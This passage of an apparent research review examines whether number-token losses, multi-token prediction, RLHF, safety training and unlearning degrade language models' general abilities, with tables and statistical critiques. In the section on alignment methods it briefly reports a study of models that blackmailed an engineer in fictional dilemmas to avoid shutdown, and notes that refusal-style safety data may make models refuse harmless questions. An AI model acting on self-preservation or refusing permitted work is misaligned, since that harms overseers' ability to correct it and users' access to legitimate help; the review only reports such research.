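Zheng and colleagues developed Digit Entropy Loss (DEL) as an alternative to penalties based on distance. It trains the model to be confident about the correct digit and ignores how far away the wrong ones are. DEL raised average accuracy on the seven mathematics tests by 1.7 to 3.8 points. One of those tests is labelled "MMLU" in the results table but contains only the mathematics questions, so it cannot show whether the model lost general knowledge.

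The closest thing to evidence about words is Zheng and colleagues' measurement of entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token and high when it is unsure. With every loss they tried, the average entropy on tokens other than digits stayed between about 0.3 and 0.5. On digits it ranged from nearly zero with the Number Token Loss to about 1 with an alternative called DIST²Loss. The number losses therefore seem to have acted mainly on digits, as intended, although a model can become less accurate without becoming less confident.

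Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models*, propose a Numerical Token Integrity Loss that measures the error in the full number as well as in each digit. If the correct answer is 0.98, a prediction of 1.01 gets most of its tokens wrong but is only 0.03 away, while 1.98 has one wrong token but is off by 1. The loss has two terms for the full number, and both are larger for 1.98. But with the weights they used, the digit term would still make the total loss larger for 1.01. They tested the loss on locating objects and text in images, reading clocks, arithmetic and mathematics. On clocks, it raised one model's accuracy from 76.2% to 87.4%. They did not test summarising, ordinary reading or general knowledge, so the results don't show whether the loss helps or harms those abilities.

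Zheng and colleagues point to a kind of harm that neither their own tests nor a typical text check would detect. Many numbers in ordinary text, such as dates, addresses and serial numbers, serve as names rather than quantities. A phone number that is wrong by one in the last digit is as useless as one that is wrong by five. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for category numbers and codes. If a distance penalty makes a model more likely to output a nearby digit instead of the correct one, the errors would appear in recalled dates and copied reference numbers, which make up a tiny part of a ROUGE or MMLU score. A test that asks a model to copy long reference numbers from a document would be easy to build and much more sensitive to these errors.

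Comparing losses over equal training steps also leaves out differences in computing time. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, each step took 3% longer with Smooth MMD than with cross-entropy, 11% longer with the Number Token Loss, and nearly three times as long with the Numerical Token Integrity Loss. In a pretraining run with fixed computing time, a model trained with the slowest loss would see only about a third as much text as one trained with cross-entropy.

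### BitTokens

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model represents numbers as well as the loss. Its method, BitTokens, turns each number into a single token that carries the 64 bits a computer would use to store it. When the model predicts that a number comes next, a separate output predicts the bits. The total loss is the cross-entropy plus ten times the loss on the number.

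The BitTokens paper reports training small models with 117 million weights from scratch on a mixture of number problems and FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Models using BitTokens scored nearly perfectly on comparing numbers and on single-step arithmetic. The paper concludes from the models' low perplexity on text that language understanding "is not impacted".

Training from scratch tests pretraining more directly than fine-tuning would. The other models in the comparison also learned arithmetic alongside text, but used different number encodings. The comparison therefore shows only whether BitTokens harms text ability more than another encoding does. Measuring how adding the number tasks and their loss affects text ability would require a model trained on FineWeb alone.

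Perplexity per token also depends on how each encoding splits numbers. Suppose a passage contains ten words and a year, and each word is one token with a loss of 3.0. If the year takes four tokens with a loss of 1.5 each, the average loss is 2.57 and the perplexity is 13. If the year is a single number token with a loss of 1.0, the average loss is 2.82 and the perplexity is 17, even though both models predict the words equally well. Scoring only the words, or using bits per byte, would remove most of this effect.

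The training mixture may also make the comparison harder to interpret. Kreitner and colleagues gave each model more examples of the tasks it was doing badly on, and text was one of the tasks. A model that learns arithmetic early can therefore spend more of its training on FineWeb text. Any resulting improvement in perplexity would be a real benefit of the whole system, but it would not show that the number loss itself has no effect on text learning.

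Kreitner and colleagues say that a fuller evaluation needs larger models and broader training data. They also leave open how to make a model take account of how a number is written. A price of 1.50 and a measurement of 1.5 have the same numerical value, but a model that confuses them would make mistakes that hardly affect perplexity.

### Predicting several tokens at once

In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next two or four tokens from each position, instead of only the next one. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropies for those tokens. Each future position has its own output layer on top of a shared network, and a user can ignore all but the one for the next token.

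"Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction" reports tests of models with seven billion weights, trained on 200 billion tokens of natural language to predict one, two or four tokens at a time. On a set of standard tests, most of them multiple-choice, the two-token model matched the ordinary one-token model and the four-token model did slightly worse. Both did better than the ordinary model on summarisation. On GSM8K, the two-token model was clearly ahead of the ordinary model after 200 billion tokens but behind it after a longer run of 500 billion. The four-token model was worse on GSM8K at both lengths.

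Gloeckle and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each of eight summarisation datasets and measured ROUGE-L. The intervals in the table treat the eight differences as independent.

| Training text | Tokens predicted | Average change in ROUGE-L | 95% interval | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens | 2 | +0.51 | +0.26 to +0.76 | 8 of 8 |
| 200 billion tokens | 4 | +0.46 | +0.09 to +0.84 | 7 of 8 |
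| 500 billion tokens | 2 | +0.28 | −0.02 to +0.59 | 6 of 8 |
| 500 billion tokens | 4 | +0.31 | −0.18 to +0.80 | 7 of 8 |

The gains are fairly consistent at 200 billion tokens but less certain at 500 billion. The results on all eight datasets come from the same pretrained models, so the intervals leave out variation between pretraining runs. One dataset also adds almost no information, since every model scored about 1 out of 100 on it.

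On SAMSum, the two-token model was 0.90 ROUGE-L points ahead after 200 billion tokens and 0.10 behind after 500 billion. If the effect of a change can swing by a full point on this dataset, a single half-point difference, like the one for Smooth MMD, is weak evidence of harm.

Gloeckle and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests are unsuited to measuring how well a model writes. That is a fair reason to add summarisation, but it doesn't explain the four-token model's losses, because the model also lost on GSM8K, which requires it to write out its answer. A team could reasonably have rejected four-token prediction after running only multiple-choice tests, or adopted it after running only summarisation.

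Part of the four-token model's drop in performance may come from its architecture. To keep the number of weights equal, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one shared layer for every extra output layer. When the four-token model predicts only the next token, the text therefore passes through three fewer layers than in the ordinary model. A control that trains the shallower network with the ordinary loss function would show how much the missing layers matter.

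The effect also depended on model size. The table shows the percentage of MBPP's short programming problems that models trained on code solved on the first attempt.

| Weights | Next token only | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 |

A check on the smallest models would have found harm from a change that helps the larger ones. With a different loss, a check on small models could miss harm that appears in larger ones. This is a problem for any check that uses a single small model, like the one for the Number Token Loss.

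The timing of the change also mattered. When Gloeckle and colleagues introduced the four-token loss late, by fine-tuning Llama 2 on code, it brought no significant improvement overall. On APPS, a harder set of programming problems, the model solved 10.0% on the first attempt after ordinary fine-tuning, 5.8% after fine-tuning with four-token prediction, and 7.8% when they also added three layers. They suspect that the new loss changes the trained weights too abruptly for the model to recover.

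### Fill-in-the-middle and the goldfish loss

Two other changes to pretraining come with explicit claims of no harm. Bavarian and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, trained models to insert text between two existing passages, as a programmer's editing tool must. They kept the usual loss, but in many of the training documents they moved a section from the middle to the end, so the model learned to write the missing section after seeing the text on both sides. They found no harm to ordinary left-to-right writing, measured by perplexity and by generated answers, across a wide range of model sizes, which makes the claim stronger than one based on a single small model. The result is also plausible because the model still predicts each piece of a rearranged document from left to right.

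Hans and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, aimed to stop models from reproducing their training data word for word. Their goldfish loss skips some tokens, and skips the same ones whenever a passage recurs, so the model never learns those tokens from that passage and has to guess them. If one token in four is skipped, a passage of 100 tokens has 25 gaps, and a model with a 50% chance of guessing each one would reproduce the whole passage about once in 34 million attempts. Hans and colleagues report much less memorisation, with little or no effect on standard benchmarks.

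Whether the goldfish loss appears to harm a model depends partly on how the comparison is matched. If the loss skips one token in four, a model that reads 100 billion tokens learns from only 75 billion. It therefore gets less training signal than a standard model that reads the same text. To learn from as many tokens as the standard model, it has to read a third more text, and its scores don't show the extra computing time. The goldfish loss is also meant to reduce memorisation, which some useful abilities depend on, such as quoting a law or a poem exactly. Average scores on standard benchmarks would hardly change if a model lost those abilities.

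### The cases compared

| Change | Compared with | Tests of ordinary text | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-only training with cross-entropy (Sharma and colleagues) | Starting model | Nine GLUE tasks | Lower on eight | Some scores may reflect failed retraining |
| Number term and weight penalty (Sharma and colleagues) | Starting model, cross-entropy | Nine GLUE tasks | Near the starting model | Two seeds, no separate language test of the number term |
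| Number Token Loss | Cross-entropy | Writing answers to MultiRC questions | Equal to two decimals | One small model, three seeds |
| Smooth MMD (Zuo and colleagues) | Cross-entropy | SAMSum, MMLU | ROUGE down by 0.5, MMLU equal | No repeated runs reported |
| Digit Entropy Loss (Zheng and colleagues) | Cross-entropy | None | Unknown | Mathematics only |
| Numerical Token Integrity Loss (Fei and colleagues) | Cross-entropy | None | Unknown | Numerical tasks only |
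| BitTokens (Kreitner and colleagues) | Other number encodings | Perplexity | No harm reported | Small models, encoding and loss changed together |
| Two-token prediction (Gloeckle and colleagues) | Next-token prediction | Standard tests, summarisation | Equal, slightly better | Later reversal on GSM8K |
| Four-token prediction (Gloeckle and colleagues) | Next-token prediction | Standard tests, summarisation | Slightly worse, slightly better | Shallower network for the next token |
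| Fill-in-the-middle | Ordinary document order | Perplexity, generated answers | No harm reported | Covers left-to-right writing only |
| Goldfish loss | Cross-entropy on every token | Standard benchmarks | Little or no harm reported | Exact recall falls by design |

The changes that clearly harmed general text ability had a strong effect on the weights and little to counteract it. Training BERT on sums did nothing to preserve its language skills. The Number Token Loss could produce very large penalties when single tokens stood for numbers up to 999. Four-token prediction was too hard for the smallest models, and it disrupted a model that had already finished its ordinary training.

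Where researchers found no clear harm to general ability, most of the training signal usually still came from cross-entropy on ordinary text, or the additional training was brief. The new term was limited in size or applied to few tokens. The results for GenBERT and the weight penalty suggest that even a large change can be fairly safe if something in the training protects the old abilities.

This pattern is tentative, because the size of the effect is hard to separate from the quality of the test. A drop of 50 points is obvious from one run, but most of these checks would have missed a drop of half a point, so some of the changes that look safest may do small but real harm. Gloeckle and colleagues found both gains and drops with multi-token prediction partly because they tested it on several kinds of task, at several model sizes and after different amounts of training. Few of the other loss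 functions have been tested in as many ways.

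## What have the checks found for alignment and safety training?

Alignment training is further training that makes a language model helpful, honest and unwilling to assist with dangerous requests. Researchers call its downsides the alignment tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who helped lead the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, divides the tax into lost performance, development expense and delayed release. No-harm checks measure lost performance, which Leike calls the performance tax.

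Leike also proposes measuring the loss by the extra computing that the aligned model needs to regain its old score. If the model must write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. For a model that needs four answers on one task in ten, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but the same rule gives 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra. Leike thinks that even a 10% tax could lose a company many customers, while a tenfold increase in computing might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. The measure doesn't work when the model has lost the ability entirely, because no number of attempts will restore the score.

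### InstructGPT

The best-known figures come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by contractors. It then trained a reward model to predict which of several answers the contractors would prefer, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to make GPT-3 produce answers with a higher predicted reward. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

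PPO lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, so they added ordinary pretraining text to the objective. They call this version PPO-ptx. Training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average of [ r(x, y) − β × log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log p(pretraining text)

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and p and p₀ are the probabilities under the model in training and the model before reinforcement learning. The β term penalises the model for moving away from its earlier answers. If the model has become 1.5 times as likely to write each token of a 100-token answer, the log ratio is about 41, and with the paper's β of 0.02 the penalty is about 0.8. The last term is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. Its weight γ is 27.8 in PPO-ptx and zero in plain PPO. Each reinforcement-learning example came with eight pretraining examples, which doubled the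 training time.

The table gives scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights. "Examples" means the prompt contained some solved cases of the same task.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | Contractors' answers only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading), F1 | No examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading), F1 | Examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
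| DROP (reading with arithmetic), F1 | No examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic), F1 | Examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, BLEU | No examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, BLEU | Examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | No examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | Examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

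With examples in the prompt, PPO lowered scores by 18 points on SQuAD, 13 on translation and 7 on DROP. Adding pretraining text reversed all of the SQuAD loss and about three quarters of the other two, and the contractors liked the answers about as much as before. SQuAD and DROP have around 10,000 questions each, so losses this large cannot come from the choice of questions. The remaining two-point loss on DROP is less certain, because it might be due to the random seed.

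The DROP scores also show a clear effect of answer format. After training on the contractors' answers alone, the score without examples fell from 27.5 to 15.8, but with examples it was slightly higher than GPT-3's. The model could still do the task once the prompt showed what an answer should look like. Examples helped much less with the losses from PPO on SQuAD and translation, which were nearly as large with them as without. But the SQuAD loss may not reflect worse reading ability. About half of the questions in this version have no answer in the passage, and the model is supposed to reply "Not in background", but a model trained to be helpful may try to answer anyway.

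Strengthening the β penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply, whereas a γ of 20 or more restored both scores. The penalty likely fell short because it applies only to answers to customers' prompts, which may rarely use the abilities that the tests measure.

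The tests also cover only a small part of what customers asked for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Contractors preferred the large InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The training therefore probably improved performance for most of these customers, although the losses in reading and translation were a real problem for anyone who used the model for those tasks.

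### Reward against retained ability

Researchers can stop alignment training early or carry it further, so testing a single finished model shows the effect of only one amount of training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect at different stages of training for OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with three billion weights. They first trained it on conversations to follow instructions. In each round of RLHF, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-reward answer to each prompt.

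These figures measure the loss of ability from just before RLHF, so they leave out any damage from the instruction training. As the reward rose over ten rounds, F1 on SQuAD and DROP fell from roughly 17 to 11, and BLEU for French-to-English translation fell from roughly 30 to 5. Average accuracy on ARC, RACE and PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning) rose and then fell, but changed by only about one percentage point.

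Scores collapsed on the abilities tested through written answers, so longer answers could explain part of the fall. Suppose the correct answer has three words and the model includes it in a 20-word sentence. Recall is 1, precision is 0.15 and F1 is 0.26. If the sentence grows to 40 words, F1 drops to 0.14, even though the model has read the passage equally well. An F1 of only 17 out of 100 before RLHF suggests that many answers were already in the wrong form.

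Lin and colleagues compared several ways of limiting the loss. The most effective was also one of the simplest, averaging each weight's values from before and after RLHF:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

At the same reward, the averaged models kept more of the old abilities than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and LoRA. To see why averaging can work well, suppose the old weights are best for the old tasks, the new weights are best for the reward, and each score falls with the square of the distance from its best point. A model halfway between them then has a quarter of the new model's loss on the old tasks and three quarters of its gain in reward.

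Lin and colleagues argue instead that the two models use partly different features of the text for related tasks, and that an average can draw on both sets of features, which are unlikely to fail together. Averaging should help most in the early layers, where different tasks need similar information about words. Their experiment supports this, since averaging only the first eight of the 26 layers improved both reward and reading, while averaging the middle or final layers gave different trade-offs.

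They then let α differ between the early, middle and late layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public assistant model, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to its own rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. They report no spread over training runs for these figures, so the evidence is weaker than the OpenLLaMA curves. They recommend an α of 0.2, which by the formula means 80% old weights and 20% new ones. A model with so small a share of the new weights would probably not keep its full reward, so anyone copying this setting should test both this mix and the reverse.

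Mixing in pretraining text, the remedy used for InstructGPT, beat weight averaging on reading but did worse on common sense and translation. The added text was up to four times as large as the RLHF data but far less than 1% of OpenLLaMA's original training text, so it may have contained too few examples of some abilities to preserve them.

### Do larger models lose less?

In Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that modest alignment interventions did not harm the performance of large models. Lin and colleagues point out that this result came from prompting a model to behave well, which leaves its weights unchanged.

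In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested RLHF on models of many sizes. They averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Average accuracy fell a lot in the small models. Models with 13 and 52 billion weights improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed about the same when it did. TriviaQA was the only test on which the large models did not improve.

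This pattern suggests that RLHF mostly made the large models better at working out what they were being asked to do. Solved examples give the same information, which would explain why the advantage disappeared when the prompt included them. The programming results suggest the same thing. RLHF improved the largest model's score on HumanEval, but a good prompt improved the original model slightly more. The negative tax is useful to people who ask plain questions, but it doesn't mean the model has learned more programming.

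Other factors changed along with model size in this experiment. Bai and colleagues collected their human feedback on answers from models with 52 billion weights, so the data suited the largest model best. Their multiple-choice format, which listed the options in the prompt, also tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

The InstructGPT figures contradict the idea that size alone protects a model. The table shows the change from GPT-3 with examples in the prompt.

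| Weights | SQuAD 2.0, PPO | Translation, PPO | SQuAD 2.0, PPO-ptx | Translation, PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | −10.8 | −9.7 | −0.5 | −3.7 |
| 6 billion | −10.0 | −5.5 | +1.5 | −1.9 |
| 175 billion | −17.8 | −13.4 | +0.2 | −3.2 |

Under plain PPO, the largest model's scores fell the most. SQuAD and translation require written answers, while most of Anthropic's tests are multiple choice, but this difference can't fully explain why the studies' results differ. The 175-billion-parameter model also lost three points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which Anthropic's large models improved. The studies also differed in their prompts, feedback and training settings, and neither team varied these one at a time.

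Bai and colleagues also warn about tests with a rigid format. After RLHF, a model concentrates its probability on fewer ways of answering, so every answer the test allows may have become very unlikely. Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary ones to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, so comparing the probabilities of two such words reveals little about what the models would write. Bai and colleagues expected tests based on free answers and human judgement to become more useful.

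### Safety training of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and safety training could also harm this reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three 32-billion-weight reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the whole chain of thought was "I should not answer this question!" In the other, SafeChain, the responses included long reasoning about each request. The table shows accuracy on GPQA and the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

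| Model | Safety data | GPQA, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | 58.6 → 35.4 | 60.4 → 0.8 |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 58.6 → 51.5 | 60.4 → 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | DirectRefusal | 55.6 → 40.4 | 50.7 → 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | SafeChain | 55.6 → 54.5 | 50.7 → 42.1 |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | 49.5 → 34.8 | 29.5 → 1.2 |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 49.5 → 41.4 | 29.5 → 30.5 |

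Training on DirectRefusal cut the s1.1 model's MATH500 score from 91.6% to 48.8%, well below the 65.2% that the original Qwen model scored before the reasoning training that produced s1.1. One plausible explanation is that five passes through a thousand one-sentence thoughts taught the model to stop thinking at length about anything. It may also have begun to refuse harmless questions. Huang and colleagues don't report reasoning lengths or refusal rates for the mathematics and science tests, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from these changes in behaviour.

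The evidence against SafeChain is weaker. The DeepSeek model answered two fewer of GPQA's 198 questions correctly, which could easily be chance. The s1.1 model lost 14 questions on GPQA, 21 of 500 on MATH500 and 3 of 30 on a mathematics competition, so it probably did get worse, although the paper reports no repeated runs. LIMO lost eight points on GPQA without becoming any safer, which looks more like ordinary damage from fine-tuning than the apparently unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning that Huang and colleagues describe.

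A control arm would help to separate the two. It could use 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts and the same training settings. If reasoning fell as far, the cause would be the style of the data rather than the safety content. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training, and argues that this attributes the drop directly to safety alignment, but the comparison can't show that without a control arm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and assumes the disputed conclusion by defining the tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning inevitably causes.

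Researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off, so the harm from DirectRefusal may have come more from its single repeated thought than from brevity. Huang and colleagues suspect that data resembling the model's own writing does less harm. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek-R1 model, and the DeepSeek model was the one model whose reasoning SafeChain hardly damaged, although that model's safety also improved relatively little.

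### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

A more systematic experiment also supports training on text the model might have written itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. For each subject, they trained some models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and others with supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers to the same prompts. They checked for forgetting on six tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, IFEval and HumanEval.

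In one study, researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new-task performance and earlier scores, so that a badly chosen learning rate would not skew the comparison. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier scores as they improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting for the same improvement, and in mathematics even small gains came with a substantial drop in earlier scores.

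Their explanation uses the KL divergence, which measures how far a new set of probabilities q is from an old set p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q × ln(q / p)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording A 50% of the time, correctly in wording B 10% of the time, and wrongly 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning only has to remove the wrong answers. If it keeps A and B in their old proportions, they rise to 83% and 17%, and the divergence from the original model is 0.51. If every answer in a supervised dataset uses wording B, fine-tuning pushes B towards 100%, and the divergence approaches 2.30. Both models would always be right, but supervised fine-tuning would have changed the model far more than the task required.

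Forgetting followed this divergence closely. In a small image-recognition experiment that the team could run to completion many times, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models the figure was 71%. (These percentages use the divergence with p and q exchanged, which predicted forgetting slightly better than the version in the formula.)

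Two further tests suggest that the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct labels calculated to be closest to the model's existing predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, fine-tuning the model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, which also makes wrong answers less likely. Training the model to make another model's wrong answers less likely gave little protection against forgetting.

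Alignment training can still do harm when a model trains on its own answers. GPT-3 was trained this way with PPO and OpenLLaMA with the best-of-32 method, and both lost a great deal of general ability. The kind of reward may explain the difference. A reward for correct answers stops changing the model once every answer is right, but a reward model can nearly always score some other answer higher than the current one. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of their training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain in reward would then require four times the divergence, so a long RLHF run can move a model far from where it began.

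The InstructGPT experiment with a higher β fits this account less well, because holding the model close to its old answers did not fully restore its reading comprehension. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a large divergence on a new task damages old abilities, or whether the relationship holds in frontier models.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues measured how well this worked with multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text and penalises any change to its representations of ordinary text. They used MMLU and the conversations in MT-Bench to test whether the model kept its general ability.

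The average MMLU score fell only slightly, but scores in virology and computer security fell much more. An average hides losses like these. If MMLU's 57 subjects were all the same size, a 30-point fall in one would lower the overall score by only about 0.5 points. A model that had become useless for virology could therefore still pass a check that allowed a one-point drop.

Unlearning is unusual because researchers want some scores to fall. They need to set a boundary, preferably before training, between the knowledge they want to remove and the related knowledge they want to keep. Harmless questions from the same field, such as how vaccines work or how a firewall blocks traffic, test that boundary much better than questions about history or law.

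### Methods chosen for showing no harm

Newer alignment research often focuses on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied models that had misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Such results measure conduct, so they don't show whether the model became worse at reading.

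In an Anthropic project, Claude searched for ways to correct alignment failures in other models, and the researchers excluded any method that hurt those models' general capabilities. This is a sensible rule for finding usable methods, but the methods that remain cannot be used to estimate how much general capability such corrections usually sacrifice.

If the ability scores are noisy, selection also makes the methods that pass look less harmful than they are. In an invented example, every method truly lowers the ability score by one point, the measured loss has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and researchers reject any method with a measured loss above two points. About three quarters of the methods pass, and their average measured loss is about 0.4 points. Testing the chosen method again with new seeds and new questions would remove this bias.

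### A real loss, a new format or an old recipe?

All three explanations have some support, and they predict different results. If a model has only changed its format, its score should recover when the prompt contains examples, when the scorer accepts longer answers, or when the test compares the probabilities of the options. This happened on DROP after GPT-3's supervised training. If the ability has become weaker, the loss should persist in all these conditions. Examples hardly reduced InstructGPT's translation loss under PPO, which is partial evidence of a weaker ability, but people would also have to read the translations to rule out a change of style.

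Showing that only small models lose ability would require training models of several sizes with the same recipe, using feedback that suits each size equally well. The Anthropic and OpenAI results conflict on whether the loss is limited to small models, and the OpenAI result shows that a large model can lose a lot of ability under a poor recipe. The recipe clearly matters, since adding pretraining text to it removed most of the loss in the same GPT-3 models.

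Newer methods can still harm general ability. In Yuan's 2026 experiment with preference training, the model lost 30 points on one task. But that model was small, as were those Lin and Shenfeld tested. The most informative experiment would train a current large model with an old and a new recipe until both reach the same reward, and include an arm trained for equally long on neutral data. With several seeds per arm and both written and multiple-choice tests, it could separate the effects of recipe and test format. Repeating it on a smaller model from the same family would show how much the results depend on model size.

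## What damage can a passed check miss?

A model can pass a no-harm check and still have lost some ability. One test may show the loss, but averaging its score with others can hide it. The training may also have damaged an ability that nobody tested, or the damage may appear only after further training. Researchers can also unintentionally bias a comparison through their choice of settings and tasks.

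### Losses inside an average

In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) describe a model that adjusts some of its weights to fit each prompt, answers, and then restores them. They prepared four models for this by training them further on long documents, then compared each with its released version on five standard tests. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

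| Model | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | PIQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.35 | +0.40 | +0.68 | 0 | −0.08 | +0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.80 | +0.20 | −0.60 | +0.80 | −1.37 | −0.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.80 | +3.00 | −1.00 | −0.40 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.50 | +1.85 | −0.34 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.47 |

They conclude that better handling of long documents comes at "no measurable general-capability cost". But Mistral's drop on HellaSwag, from 72.85% to 69.05%, is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. With all 10,042 HellaSwag questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.45 points. Even if we treat the two models' answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.64 points, so the drop is about six standard errors.

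The team may have used fewer questions. All six HellaSwag scores for the three larger models are multiples of 0.05%, as they would be with a sample of 2,000 questions. With that sample, the drop is 2.7 standard errors if the two models' answers are independent, and 5.4 if we compare them question by question and 10% of the answers change between right and wrong. Either way, this version of Mistral is very probably worse at HellaSwag than the released one.

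The new method may not have caused the HellaSwag loss. Ouyang, Cai and Hu also trained a control arm on the same documents without the weight adjustments, but they left it out of their table of general abilities. That ordinary training lowered Mistral's average on RULER, a set of long-document tests, from 70.6 to 62.9, so it could have lowered the HellaSwag score too. Running HellaSwag on the control arm would test this and take little compute.

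The paper's conclusion has some merit. The paper reports every score and identifies Mistral as the one notable regression, and the mean change across all four models is only −0.06 points. Mistral also gained 3.0 points on RULER, and some users would accept losing a few points on HellaSwag for that gain. The conclusion is reasonable for the method's typical effect, but it's wrong for Mistral, where the paper's table shows a measurable loss.

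Averaging over five tests dilutes a loss on any one of them, so a rule that permitted a one-point fall in the average would allow a five-point loss on a single test, and more if another test improved. Qwen3-4B's average did not change, although four of its five scores fell, because a three-point gain on ARC-Easy cancelled the losses. Those four losses are small enough to be chance, but the average would also have hidden real losses of the same size. A single score can dilute losses in the same way, as with the number tokens that made up 1.5% of the MultiRC answers.

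*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning that improves how models produce random outputs. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande rose on average, but arithmetic got worse.

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, use a measure that prevents gains from cancelling losses:

forgetting = average over tests of max(0, score before − score after)

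They also report the largest single decline. For Mistral, forgetting would be 1.15 points and the largest decline 3.80. But the forgetting measure also counts random declines as harm. If a harmless change shifts each score at random with an SD of one point, forgetting will average 0.4 points. The measure therefore needs a baseline, such as the forgetting between two control runs.

### Written answers

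Shi and colleagues also give an example of a check that would have passed because it lacked the right test. They fine-tuned three small models on 9,600 short questions and answers that stated new facts, once with biomedical facts and once with facts about energy and engineering. The table shows the average changes over the six resulting models.

| Test | Form of answer | Change in points | Median words before | Median words after |
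|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | written | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| BBH | written | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | written | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
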